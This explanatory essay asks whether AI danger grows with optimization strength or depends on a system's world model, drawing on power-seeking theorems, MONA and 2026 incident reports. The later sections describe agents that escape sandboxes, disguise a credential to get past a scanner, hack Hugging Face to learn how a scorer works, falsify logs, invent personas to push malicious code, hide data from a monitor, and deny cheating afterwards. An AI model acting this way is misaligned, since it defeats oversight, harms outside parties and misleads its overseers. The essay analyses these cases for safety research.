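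The oracle's operators would look for a cancer cure by asking for the most likely scenario in which someone finds one within ten years. The oracle might describe a university scientist who combines two existing therapies, which people could then test. This partly answers the argument that most plans that would work are dangerous, because the oracle selects scenarios by how likely people are to bring them about as well as by whether they end in a cure.

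Byrnes noticed that once the first cure was in the news, the most likely way to cure Alzheimer's disease might be for the scientists in Mexico to ask their oracle. The system would then have to predict its own answer, so he suggested asking instead about a cure found by people with no access to an AI oracle.

In the discussion below the post, Byrnes distinguished optimization inside a computation from optimization through causes in the real world. A chess program looks ahead through chess moves. Each calculation also switches transistors in a physical computer, but how good a move is has nothing to do with the physical effects of the switching, such as whether it happens to send out a radio signal. Byrnes also distinguished foresight from learning by accident, where a system repeats something because it happened to work before. He thought only foresight about real-world causes was unusually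 dangerous.

One commenter objected that the boundary between the computation and the world exists only in people's models. The commenter recalled a program that had no information about its rivals but learned to win a competition by claiming so much memory that rival programs on the same machine ran out. The commenter then imagined a program that tries only to fill its memory with zeros. By chance, it discovers a security flaw that gives it more memory to fill, and then network requests that bring back more zeros. Its traffic eventually disables the internet, and it goes on to generate deadly radiation.

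How much luck this takes depends on how the program learns. Suppose the story requires five discoveries, and a random attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of making each one. If the program got more zeros only after making all five at once, it would need about 10³⁰ attempts. If each discovery brought in more zeros and the program kept whatever worked, it would need only about 5 million. So the objection is serious for a system that keeps learning while it runs and whose side effects raise its score. It is much weaker for a network that has finished learning, because the network can't keep a lucky discovery.

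Byrnes's next post, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, relied on restrictions of this sort. Developers would fix the training data in advance, stop all learning before anyone used the system, and use it only to answer questions. Training on fixed data rewards a network for predicting what is already in the data, not for making the world more predictable. Byrnes now considered self-unawareness unnecessary and thought it might make the oracle worse at modelling the world, since knowing how one came to believe something is useful. He later added notes saying he was less confident in part of the safety argument and no longer excited about the approach.

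Two other comments on the original proposal apply to restricted world models in general. One reader agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe but said nobody knew how to build one, because a system that predicts the world may do better if it knows it affects the world. Another reader had worked for an advertising company that removed personal details from its data to meet European legal standards. The company later found that it could still narrow any customer's identity down to about three people. Deleting every mention of a fact may not be enough to hide it from a system that is very good at finding patterns.

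### Leaving the off switch out of the plan

A more limited approach is to falsify only one part of the world model. Koen Holtman, a researcher who joined the discussion of the 2021 conversations, proposed an agent that plans as if its stop button did nothing. The button would work in reality, but in the model the agent uses to choose actions, the software ignores the signal and keeps running.

Omohundro's chess robot shows why this could help. Suppose again that it faces a 50% chance of being shut down before it can win 1,000 games, and can cut this to 10% by using up the time for 300 of them:

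| Model used for planning | Expected wins if it leaves the button alone | Expected wins if it interferes |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 500 | 630 |
| The button does nothing | 1,000 | 700 |

The robot interferes with the button when it plans with the accurate model, while the false model predicts that interfering would only waste 300 games. But the false model also gives the robot no reason to protect the button if something else is about to break it, a side effect that Holtman acknowledged.

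Yudkowsky doubted that such a false belief would survive as a system became more intelligent. He compared it to training a simple system to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, and expected a much smarter version to start acting as if the answer were 4. Holtman tries to avoid this by having developers build the false part of the world model themselves instead of training the agent to believe it. This seems workable when they can separate the agent's hardware from the rest of the model. It would be much harder in a language model, where nobody has specified which parameters represent the off switch.

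### From chess to the galaxy

Ngo used a series of tasks to ask where a search for effective plans becomes dangerous. The original argument was about an oracle that finds a cure for cancer, and he asked whether it would still work with other goals:

1. Beat a grandmaster at chess.
2. Write a poem as good as Shakespeare's.
3. Solve the Riemann hypothesis.
4. Found a billion-dollar company.
5. Cure cancer.
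6. Found a ten-trillion-dollar company.
7. Take over the United States.
8. Solve the AI alignment problem.
9. Take over the galaxy.

Ngo thought the argument clearly fails for chess, very likely fails for the poem, and probably fails for the Riemann hypothesis. He granted that it works for taking over the galaxy. Since the argument has the same structure in each case, he wanted to know what makes curing cancer more like taking over the galaxy than like playing chess.

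One reply was that safety depends mostly on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. These can vary separately:

| | Isolated from the world | Entangled with the world |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | Beating a grandmaster | Booking a trip |
| Harder | Solving the Riemann hypothesis | Founding a ten-trillion-dollar company |

Difficulty seems to matter mainly when a task is entangled with the world. When a task is both difficult and entangled, the easy, harmless plans fail and the remaining ones are more likely to require control over other people or their resources. This fits the weak form of the kind view. Neither difficulty nor entanglement alone explains which tasks people consider dangerous. Mathematicians have failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, while entrepreneurs have founded many billion-dollar companies, yet founding such a company seems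 the riskier task to give to an AI system. Planning a trip is entangled with the world because it involves airlines, hotels and money, but nearly all the plans that would work are harmless.

Ngo was not satisfied with that reply. He asked why the danger should begin at one level of difficulty and entanglement instead of at half or twice that level, and nobody gave a figure. Taking over a country, at the top of the list, is already a harmful goal, so it can't show whether a system would seek power as a means to something harmless. The tasks in the middle are more informative, but people disagree about them.

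Some of this disagreement comes from describing a system's task without saying what the system searches over. For example, an oracle can beat a chess grandmaster by playing well or by hinting at his affair. Similarly, a program could search for a molecule that blocks a cancer protein or for a plan to rid the world of cancer. Only the search over plans has to account for what hospitals, companies and governments will do.

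The size of the search space matters too. One commenter imagined an unlimited computer that tests every possible arrangement of atoms in an accurate simulation, looking for the smallest one that works as a logic gate. The commenter thought the search should be safe for arrangements of about 100 atoms, although no real computer could do it. A search through much larger arrangements might find a computer running an AI program.

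Ngo cared more about the first systems able to do each task than about what an unlimited optimizer would do. He hoped that these systems would be much better at science than at taking over the world. Humans came to dominate the planet without solving the Riemann hypothesis, which shows that one ability can arrive long before another. Developers could aim for the reverse order, with systems able to solve such problems before they can take over. But Ngo accepted that a sufficiently capable system might be able to take over even if that were one of its weaker skills.

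### Useful science with a restricted world model

AlphaFold shows that a system can contribute a lot to biology without any model of people or of itself. But it only predicts. Formal proof is the best example so far of a field where a system that also searches can contribute a lot without such models.

In formal proof, mathematicians write statements in a computer language such as Lean, and a small program checks every step of a proposed proof. DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method, and Lean checked its attempts. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people translated them into Lean. Other developers have since built strong provers from language models.

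These systems are safe to use mainly because of the checker. If Lean accepts a proof, the proof is valid however the prover found it, so nobody has to trust the prover. Kosoy's safety argument depended instead on the system knowing nothing about the physical world. Provers built from language models don't meet that condition, because they are first trained on text and code that people wrote. A comment on the 2021 conversations proposed combining the two protections by hiding enough about the physical world and human biology that a narrow AI couldn't take over, and using only answers that people can verify.

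Verified proofs have practical uses as well. Engineers can prove that software meets its specification, which makes it harder to attack. But the checker can't verify that the specification describes what they want. Most scientific questions have no such checker; for example, no program can confirm that a new drug is safe by analyzing a description of it.

Ngo thought systems could also do science from recorded data. A file of results from a particle collider seemed to him very different from what someone piloting a body sees and hears. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He thought analysing observations the AI had not influenced was more dangerous than mathematics but possibly less dangerous than active science, in which the system also plans experiments. An experiment has to produce different results depending on which hypothesis is true, so a system that designs one must predict the effects of its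 own choices.

Those predictions have to cover more of the world in some fields than in others. A system choosing the next chemical reaction for an automated laboratory might need to model only the chemicals and the equipment. One that runs clinical trials has to predict whether patients will take their pills, whether doctors will follow the instructions, and what would persuade a regulator to approve the drug.

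## Does danger depend on how far ahead a system plans?

A clinical trial can take years, so a system that runs one has to base what it does today partly on distant results. This could make it more dangerous than a system that plans only for the next hour. Gathering resources or disabling an off switch usually sets a system back at first and helps it later, so a system that plans only for the short term has less reason to do either.

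### Putting a value on later rewards

In reinforcement learning, developers usually control how much the future matters with a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. The system multiplies a reward by γ once for every step it has to wait. Suppose it can take a reward of 0.5 now, or keep its options open and receive a reward of 1 in ten steps:

| Discount factor | Present value of the later reward | What the system does |
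|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 | Takes 0.5 now |
| 0.99 | 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90 | Keeps its options open |

The choice switches at a γ of about 0.93. A lower discount factor doesn't make the system less intelligent, and it may still be able to work out how to get the larger reward. Discounting also doesn't set a fixed point after which rewards stop counting. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 1,000 steps away is worth only 0.00004, but the system would still work towards a reward that distant if it were large enough.

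A fixed cut-off makes the effect on shutdown easier to calculate. Omohundro's chess robot could cut its chance of an immediate shutdown from 50% to 10% by giving up the time for 300 games. If it counts only wins within the time it takes to play H games, it expects 0.5H wins if it does nothing and 0.9(H − 300) if it protects itself. Protecting itself gives more expected wins only if H is above 675, so a robot that looked 500 games ahead would leave its off switch alone even if it understood what the switch did.

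### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the argument for instrumental convergence into mathematics. They studied an agent that moves between a finite number of states, collects a reward in each, and always makes the best possible choice. They defined the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

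power = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of (V − R)

V is the highest total discounted reward the agent can collect from that state onwards, and R is the reward for the state it is already in. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state with no way out has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

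The proofs work by rearranging rewards. Suppose an agent can end up in any of ten states and stay there, and one of those states is being switched off. If ten different rewards are assigned to the states in every possible order, being switched off gets the highest reward in a tenth of the arrangements. In the rest, a patient agent avoids being switched off. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they say that "most" reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

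An agent's patience matters because the alternatives to shutdown may be far away. Suppose the agent can switch off at once, or walk down a corridor for ten steps and then choose one of nine rooms to stay in. Each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, which the agent collects on every step it spends there. The chance that switching off is the best choice is 0.5 − 0.4γ¹⁰, where γ is the discount factor, which is higher for a more patient agent.

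| Discount factor | Chance that switching off is best |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 14% |
| Approaching 1 | 10% |

With a discount factor of 0, the agent compares only the rewards on the next step, so the number of rooms beyond the corridor doesn't affect its choice.

Some of Turner and colleagues' theorems hold for every discount factor γ, but they require a strict symmetry. The futures available after one action must include a copy, with the states relabelled, of the futures available after the other. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments satisfy this. Their theorem about avoiding shutdown applies much more widely, but only to agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ = 1. They also proved that an action that gains power at γ = 1 still does so when γ is close enough to 1, but they left open whether such actions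 are also optimal for most reward functions when γ is that close to 1.

The theorems cover optimal agents that can observe everything relevant, and no real system is like that. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over. They also conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### From keeping options open to taking over

Two philosophers argue that results like these provide little support for predictions of catastrophe. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers an agent with random desires about how the whole world turns out, including what the agent does. In a one-off choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With more actions to choose from, it is more likely to prefer those with more predictable results. When one choice leads to others, it is also more likely to prefer actions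 that leave it more choices later.

These biases can be very small. An action counts as favoured if the agent is more likely to choose it than if it picked at random, so with ten actions, an 11% chance is enough. Gallow found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. He did find one towards preserving the agent's current desires, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires agents to preserve them.

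Gallow also points out that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because trying would take time and might fail. An agent that only wants to deliver milk quickly would delay the milk by stopping to gather resources. This objection is weaker for an agent with a long horizon, which has more time to make up for the time spent gathering resources.

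Gallow's result conflicts with Turner and colleagues' less than it seems to, because their agents care only about which states they visit, while his may also care about how they got there. For example, an agent that wants to calculate π without interruption may reject a detour that would give it more computers. Neither model shows which desires training would produce.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that catastrophe requires much more than an interest in power. An agent would have to want so much power that humanity permanently lost control, and care too little about the consequences to hold back. Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He adds that a tendency to avoid shutdown would make a hostile system harder to stop, but that this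 tendency doesn't show the system would be hostile.

He also proposes that designers could use the theorems to their advantage by replacing the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. By the same counting argument, if Dreamland had 99 states and there were nine rooms outside, the highest reward would be in Dreamland in 99 of every 108 cases, or about 92%, so most patient agents would choose to go there.

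The natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would realize that all these states are much the same and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply but says it also undermines the original argument. If 99 versions of counting sheep amount to one option, we can infer little about what an agent will prefer from the number of states outside shutdown.

His most general objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on rearrangements of them, so an agent that values shutdown most will shut down. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this, writing that people without other information should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power under the conditions of their theorems. They accepted that designers try to choose good reward functions, but warned that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

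Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that an AI system might want power too weakly to seek human extinction, just as a state can seek power without trying to destroy every rival. They say the strength of these arguments is still being investigated. The theorems give a reason to expect that a longer planning horizon makes keeping options open more attractive, but they don't show how far an agent would go to do so.

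### Should governments ban long-term planners?

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that sufficiently capable long-term planning agents would have an incentive to deceive people and resist control. They think testing is unlikely to reveal this, because an agent that can plan beyond the end of a test may have a reason to behave well until the test is over. They therefore propose that governments forbid developers from building such agents, strictly control the resources needed to make them, and make reporting mandatory.

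This would apply only to systems that combine high capability with a long planning horizon, so it would not cover AlphaFold. But regulators would have to set thresholds for both. They could read the discount factor in a simple program, whereas a language model trained in several stages may have no single number that describes how much weight it gives to later outcomes. *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) favours regulating agents by what they do without human involvement, which is easier to observe.

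### An agent that stops caring when the door opens

Another approach is to build capable agents with short horizons. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room. It communicates only by showing text to a human operator, who types replies and gives it rewards. It tries to maximize its reward for the current episode and places no value on rewards in later episodes. If the operator goes to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent receives no reward for any remaining steps.

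The agent can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then its rewards for that episode are fixed. Taking over the world would therefore earn it no extra reward, even if it knew how. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter proved that, under their assumptions, the agent would eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor.

The design has a loophole because the agent has to learn what its reward is. It might conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer has stored, rather than the number the operator typed. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that would later change the stored number. To prevent this, the design penalizes explanations that need more memory to predict what happens during an episode. The safety proof assumes that any accurate explanation involving the outside world needs more memory than the true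 one. If that holds and the penalty is strong enough, the agent will almost certainly settle on a harmless explanation eventually, though perhaps not early on.

Nobody could run this agent, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. The operator also rewards answers that seem right, so the agent has an incentive to be convincing rather than correct. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter don't consider this dangerous, because people can find the errors and improve their methods. That may be too optimistic if someone acts on a convincing but wrong answer about a vaccine or a power station.

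### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a more practical way to shorten the horizon. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the total of current and future rewards. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, adjusts it to increase only this sum:

reward for the current step + an overseer's approval of that step

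The overseer judges whether each step looks useful for the future, without seeing how it turns out. The system can therefore learn long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer. It gains nothing from setting up a trick that works later.

They compared the two methods on three tasks, two of which used versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model:

| Task | Result of ordinary training | Result with MONA |
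|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Correct but trivial tests, and programs that did badly on better ones | Lower scores on its own tests, but better programs |
| Summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Summaries that secretly conveyed nationality | Decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
| Push one of two boxes into a hole watched by a camera | Blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes | Pushed in one box |

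In the loan task, nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, so the model trained in the ordinary way conveyed nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh.

Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods the same feedback, so these experiments come close to testing the effect of planning horizon alone. In the box task, they also tried intermediate horizons, and cheating became more likely as the horizon grew. But if the overseer's judgements were inaccurate, the system needed a longer horizon to do the task well. The experiments were small, with only two steps in each language-model task and a simple simulated grid for the box task.

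The method also requires that approval not be based on real outcomes. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on decisions made by a fixed copy of the model, the hidden signals returned.

The drawback of MONA is that the system misses good strategies that its overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move AlphaGo played in its match against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a mistake, and people understood that it was brilliant only after the game. A system trained with MONA would probably not have learned to play it. The researchers developed MONA for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for current ones yet, because mistakes by current systems do limited damage.

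### Long tasks and distant goals

Meanwhile, developers are training systems to work for longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress with a "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, though a later correction reduced recent values by up to 20%. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, is about 12 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only "at least 16 hours", because it considers higher values unreliable with its current tasks.

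The length of a task doesn't measure how far into the future a model's goals extend. A person can spend eight hours answering emails without looking much beyond the next message, or choose a pension in ten minutes by thinking about the next 40 years. One AI safety researcher argued in June 2026 that developers run reinforcement learning over a week at most, so models will probably learn to seek short-term reward rather than ambitious long-term goals.

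Long tasks can be risky even when a system has no distant goals. Suppose each action has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. The chance of at least one harmful action is about 1% over 100 actions and 63% over 10,000, even if the system never plans beyond its next action.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes problems with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a conjecture in geometry, but it also kept trying when it met restrictions that had made earlier models stop. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them to the public website GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to isolate it, then submitted the results to GitHub.

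In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled it while its code was running. It wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

That example also bears on Thorstad's case against catastrophe. He notes that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and explained why this would be wrong. He takes this as evidence that language models understand the limits on a goal. OpenAI's later model evidently understood that the scanner was meant to stop it, but it still didn't comply.

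OpenAI suspended use of the model, trained it to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that examines the whole series of the model's actions and can pause its work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour and missed only cases the company judged minor. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks, though in the same month a swarm of its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

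These incidents are better evidence about persistence than about goals for the distant future. The model was trying to finish its current task, and OpenAI doesn't report that it tried to gain power for later use. The incidents also don't isolate the effect of task length, because the new model may have differed from earlier ones in other ways, such as its skill at finding security flaws.

### A long horizon on a small board

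AlphaZero is far-sighted within a game. It is trained on the final result, with no discount for delay, so a win on move 150 is worth as much as a win on move 30. But the future it plans over ends with the game and contains only board positions. The power-seeking theorems could apply to such a game without implying any danger to people. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts because being caught ends the game. Surviving gives the player more power in their sense, but only within the maze.

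A short horizon doesn't make a system harmless. A chatbot that maximizes approval for each reply may tell users what they want to hear, and MONA can't fix this because the harm takes only one step. An algorithm can raise prices without planning years ahead. A single step could be as small as a chess move or as large as a complete plan for running a company. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep each step small enough that an overseer can evaluate it and the system can't do unacceptable damage in it.

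## What happens when a general agent is given a narrow goal?

An agent that can run code and use the internet may have a goal as narrow as AlphaZero's but many more ways to achieve it. If it does harm while pursuing a harmless goal, then a modest goal is not enough to keep people safe, as defenders of the quantity view have long argued. The kind view predicts that the agent would do such harm only where it knows about things outside its task and can reach them.

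### Winning at chess without playing better

In a 2025 study, the nonprofit Palisade Research let language models run commands on a computer and told them to win a game against the chess program Stockfish. Some of the models tampered with the game's files. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, which were trained to reason at length before answering, often tried this on their own. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

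Stockfish was a far better player than any of these models and had the same goal of winning the game. But it made only legal moves, because its search considers no other actions. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) calls this the "reduced, abstracted world" of chess engines. If danger depended on strength at the task, we would have expected Stockfish to cheat before the language models did.

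Many language models are still weak at chess. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), six models played against Stockfish limited to a rating of 1320, roughly the level of a casual club player, and chose their moves from a list of candidates. Five of the six typically reached positions about as bad as those of a player choosing at random. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, held its own at a rating of 2200, but Stockfish at full strength is much better.

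The chess study is good evidence that a harmless goal doesn't guarantee harmless behaviour. Most people asked to win a game of chess would assume that only legal moves count, but some of the models didn't limit themselves to legal moves. The harm was very small, since it affected only a chess game. And because the models had almost no chance of winning honestly, the study is little evidence of what they would do against an opponent they could beat.

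The models that were better at solving problems needed less prompting to cheat, which gives some support to the weak quantity view. But they had also been trained differently, and training that rewards correct answers may both make a model more capable and teach it to look for shortcuts.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software when run with reduced safeguards. It used a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to use one particular flaw in one program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to the already released GPT-5.6 Sol.

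METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found during a six-day investigation at OpenAI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the internal model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

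If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 3.5% attacked Hugging Face. But most of the agents that used the message board were willing to help. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, even though they recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task. At least one agent refused because it considered the attack malicious.

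Many of the agents on the board had been given impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be attacked through the specified flaw. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking the programs. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got each flag and fail them for cheating. Hundreds of them then worked on ways to fool the scorer.

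According to METR, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. Fortune (2026) had earlier reported that they were looking for answers to the benchmark. Answers would have been of little use to the many agents already confident that their tasks were impossible.

OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to get around, so the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they had calculated. This would still have been cheating, but it would not have affected anyone outside OpenAI. A system that knew nothing about scorers would have had no reason to investigate one, so the attack depended on a world model that was broad enough to include the scorer but wrong about how it worked.

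The traffic networks that learned to stop cars on a ramp also exploited a gap between a score and what people wanted. They could do so only inside a simulation, whereas OpenAI's agents could reach another company's servers.

### Did the agents seek power?

The agents' behaviour fits Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis in some ways. Agents told to attack different programs all found it useful to have internet access, login credentials, administrator rights and information about the scorer. Some also falsified parts of the record of their actions. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, though the cases it found were small tests. In the reasoning it examined, the agents aimed to deceive the scorer and did not mention deceiving people.

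However, Bostrom's thesis is about agents with very different goals, whereas these agents were all trying to pass a test by capturing a flag. Nearly all of them were also copies of the same model. They may have used the same means only because similar systems solve similar problems in similar ways.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others, unlike Omohundro's chess robot, whose only goal is to win its own games. METR reports that agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers, and an OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. This is closer to the complicated motives Amodei describes than to the pursuit of a single goal.

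Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running, for reasons METR could not determine, and the attack began to fade. When Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, some of them noted that they had lost access and waited for it to return. Waiting is much milder than permanently stopping an operator, as the chess robot might do. But OpenAI reports that agents compromised more of its own systems after 13 July, a period METR did not investigate.

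The behaviour happened more than once. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's technical report says that agents had already communicated in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in early July. OpenAI then wiped the system the agents had used for messages and restarted its tests on 7 July. By the evening of 8 July, a new set of agents had set up another message board.

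METR's account has some weaknesses. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and sometimes described the agents too charitably. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication, although METR says that the report notes any other removal that was important to the conclusions.

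ExploitGym's goal is also less harmless than winning at chess, since OpenAI had asked the agents to hack something. That they hacked something else shows that an agent with permission to attack one target may attack others, but it is weaker evidence about an agent whose task is to prove a theorem or book a trip. OpenAI's long-horizon model is a better example of a harmless task leading to a security breach, because it broke out of its sandbox just to submit its results.

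### Agents with permission to use the internet

Later in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, discovered that some of the agents it was testing had targeted real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had asked seven models to solve a security challenge on simulated computer networks. The models had internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

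| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it said that in several cases the agents nearly succeeded.

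AISI thinks the agents did this because they were trying to complete the task. An error in some of the prompts led agents to believe that they could not succeed without going beyond the task. But other agents did the same when they had all the instructions they needed, so blocked tasks can't be the whole explanation. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several they could not, but it did not explain how they were allowed to use the internet. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

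The software developer Simon Willison wrote that he was not surprised the agents attacked real targets, given that they had open internet access and no filters. His point supports the kind view, because agents on an isolated network could not have contacted the maintainer. But access was not enough to cause the behaviour, since nothing similar happened in the other 112 runs.

The models may also differ less than they appear to in the table. About 21% of Mythos 5's runs included an unsanctioned action, compared with 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. That agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent, and one unusual run could have led to unsanctioned actions in several others.

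None of AISI's agents tried to escape from the sandbox. OpenAI's agents did escape, even though the company had tried to keep them off the internet. So a capable agent may find ways to gain affordances that its designers did not give it. This is the strongest evidence in these cases for the claim that restrictions fail against a strong enough optimizer. But the agents started out able to run code on a networked computer, and they knew a lot about computer security. Stockfish has neither advantage, and making it better at chess would not provide them.

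### Do stronger models overstep more often?

Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI had tested by July sometimes cheated in cybersecurity evaluations by doing something prohibited or out of scope to reach its goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often did not admit to cheating.

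In September, AISI compared three OpenAI models in a simulation with no connection to the real internet. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the test included a summary of earlier failed attempts. AISI measured how often each model completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked for such an attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed one, GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did in 29.2%.

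Astra was also much better at hacking than Sol. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test that AISI published in December, in which models had to take control of a well-defended simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The September results therefore appear to fit the weak quantity view, because the stronger model did more harm in the same setting.

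But a completed attack requires both a decision to attack and the skill to finish. Suppose both models had attempted an attack in 35% of runs, and 18% of Sol's attempts and 83% of Astra's had succeeded. The results would have been almost the same as AISI's, even though the models were equally willing to attack. AISI also found that Astra engaged in more unsanctioned activity in general, so the difference is probably not all due to skill at the final step. Greater willingness and greater skill would each make Astra more dangerous in practice, but they require different remedies.

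The models were also trained differently. OpenAI says it improved Astra's alignment by changing its training data and how it was graded during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's own tests suggest that these changes worked. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to take harmful, unauthorized actions in realistic browsing and office tasks.

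| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an unrequested supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorized target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: took control of a well-defended network | No runs | Every completed run |

OpenAI has an interest in showing that its new model behaves well, but both sets of results could be accurate. A model might stay within its limits during ordinary work and still overstep when the approved approaches have failed, which is the situation AISI simulated. The results could also be misleading in either direction if Astra noticed that it was in a simulation and changed its behavior, which AISI considers the main limitation of its test.

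Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks, but the test can't show how many.

AISI also changed the instructions while keeping the model the same. It told Astra that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on targets elsewhere on the simulated internet.

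## How dangerous can a narrow optimizer be in human hands?

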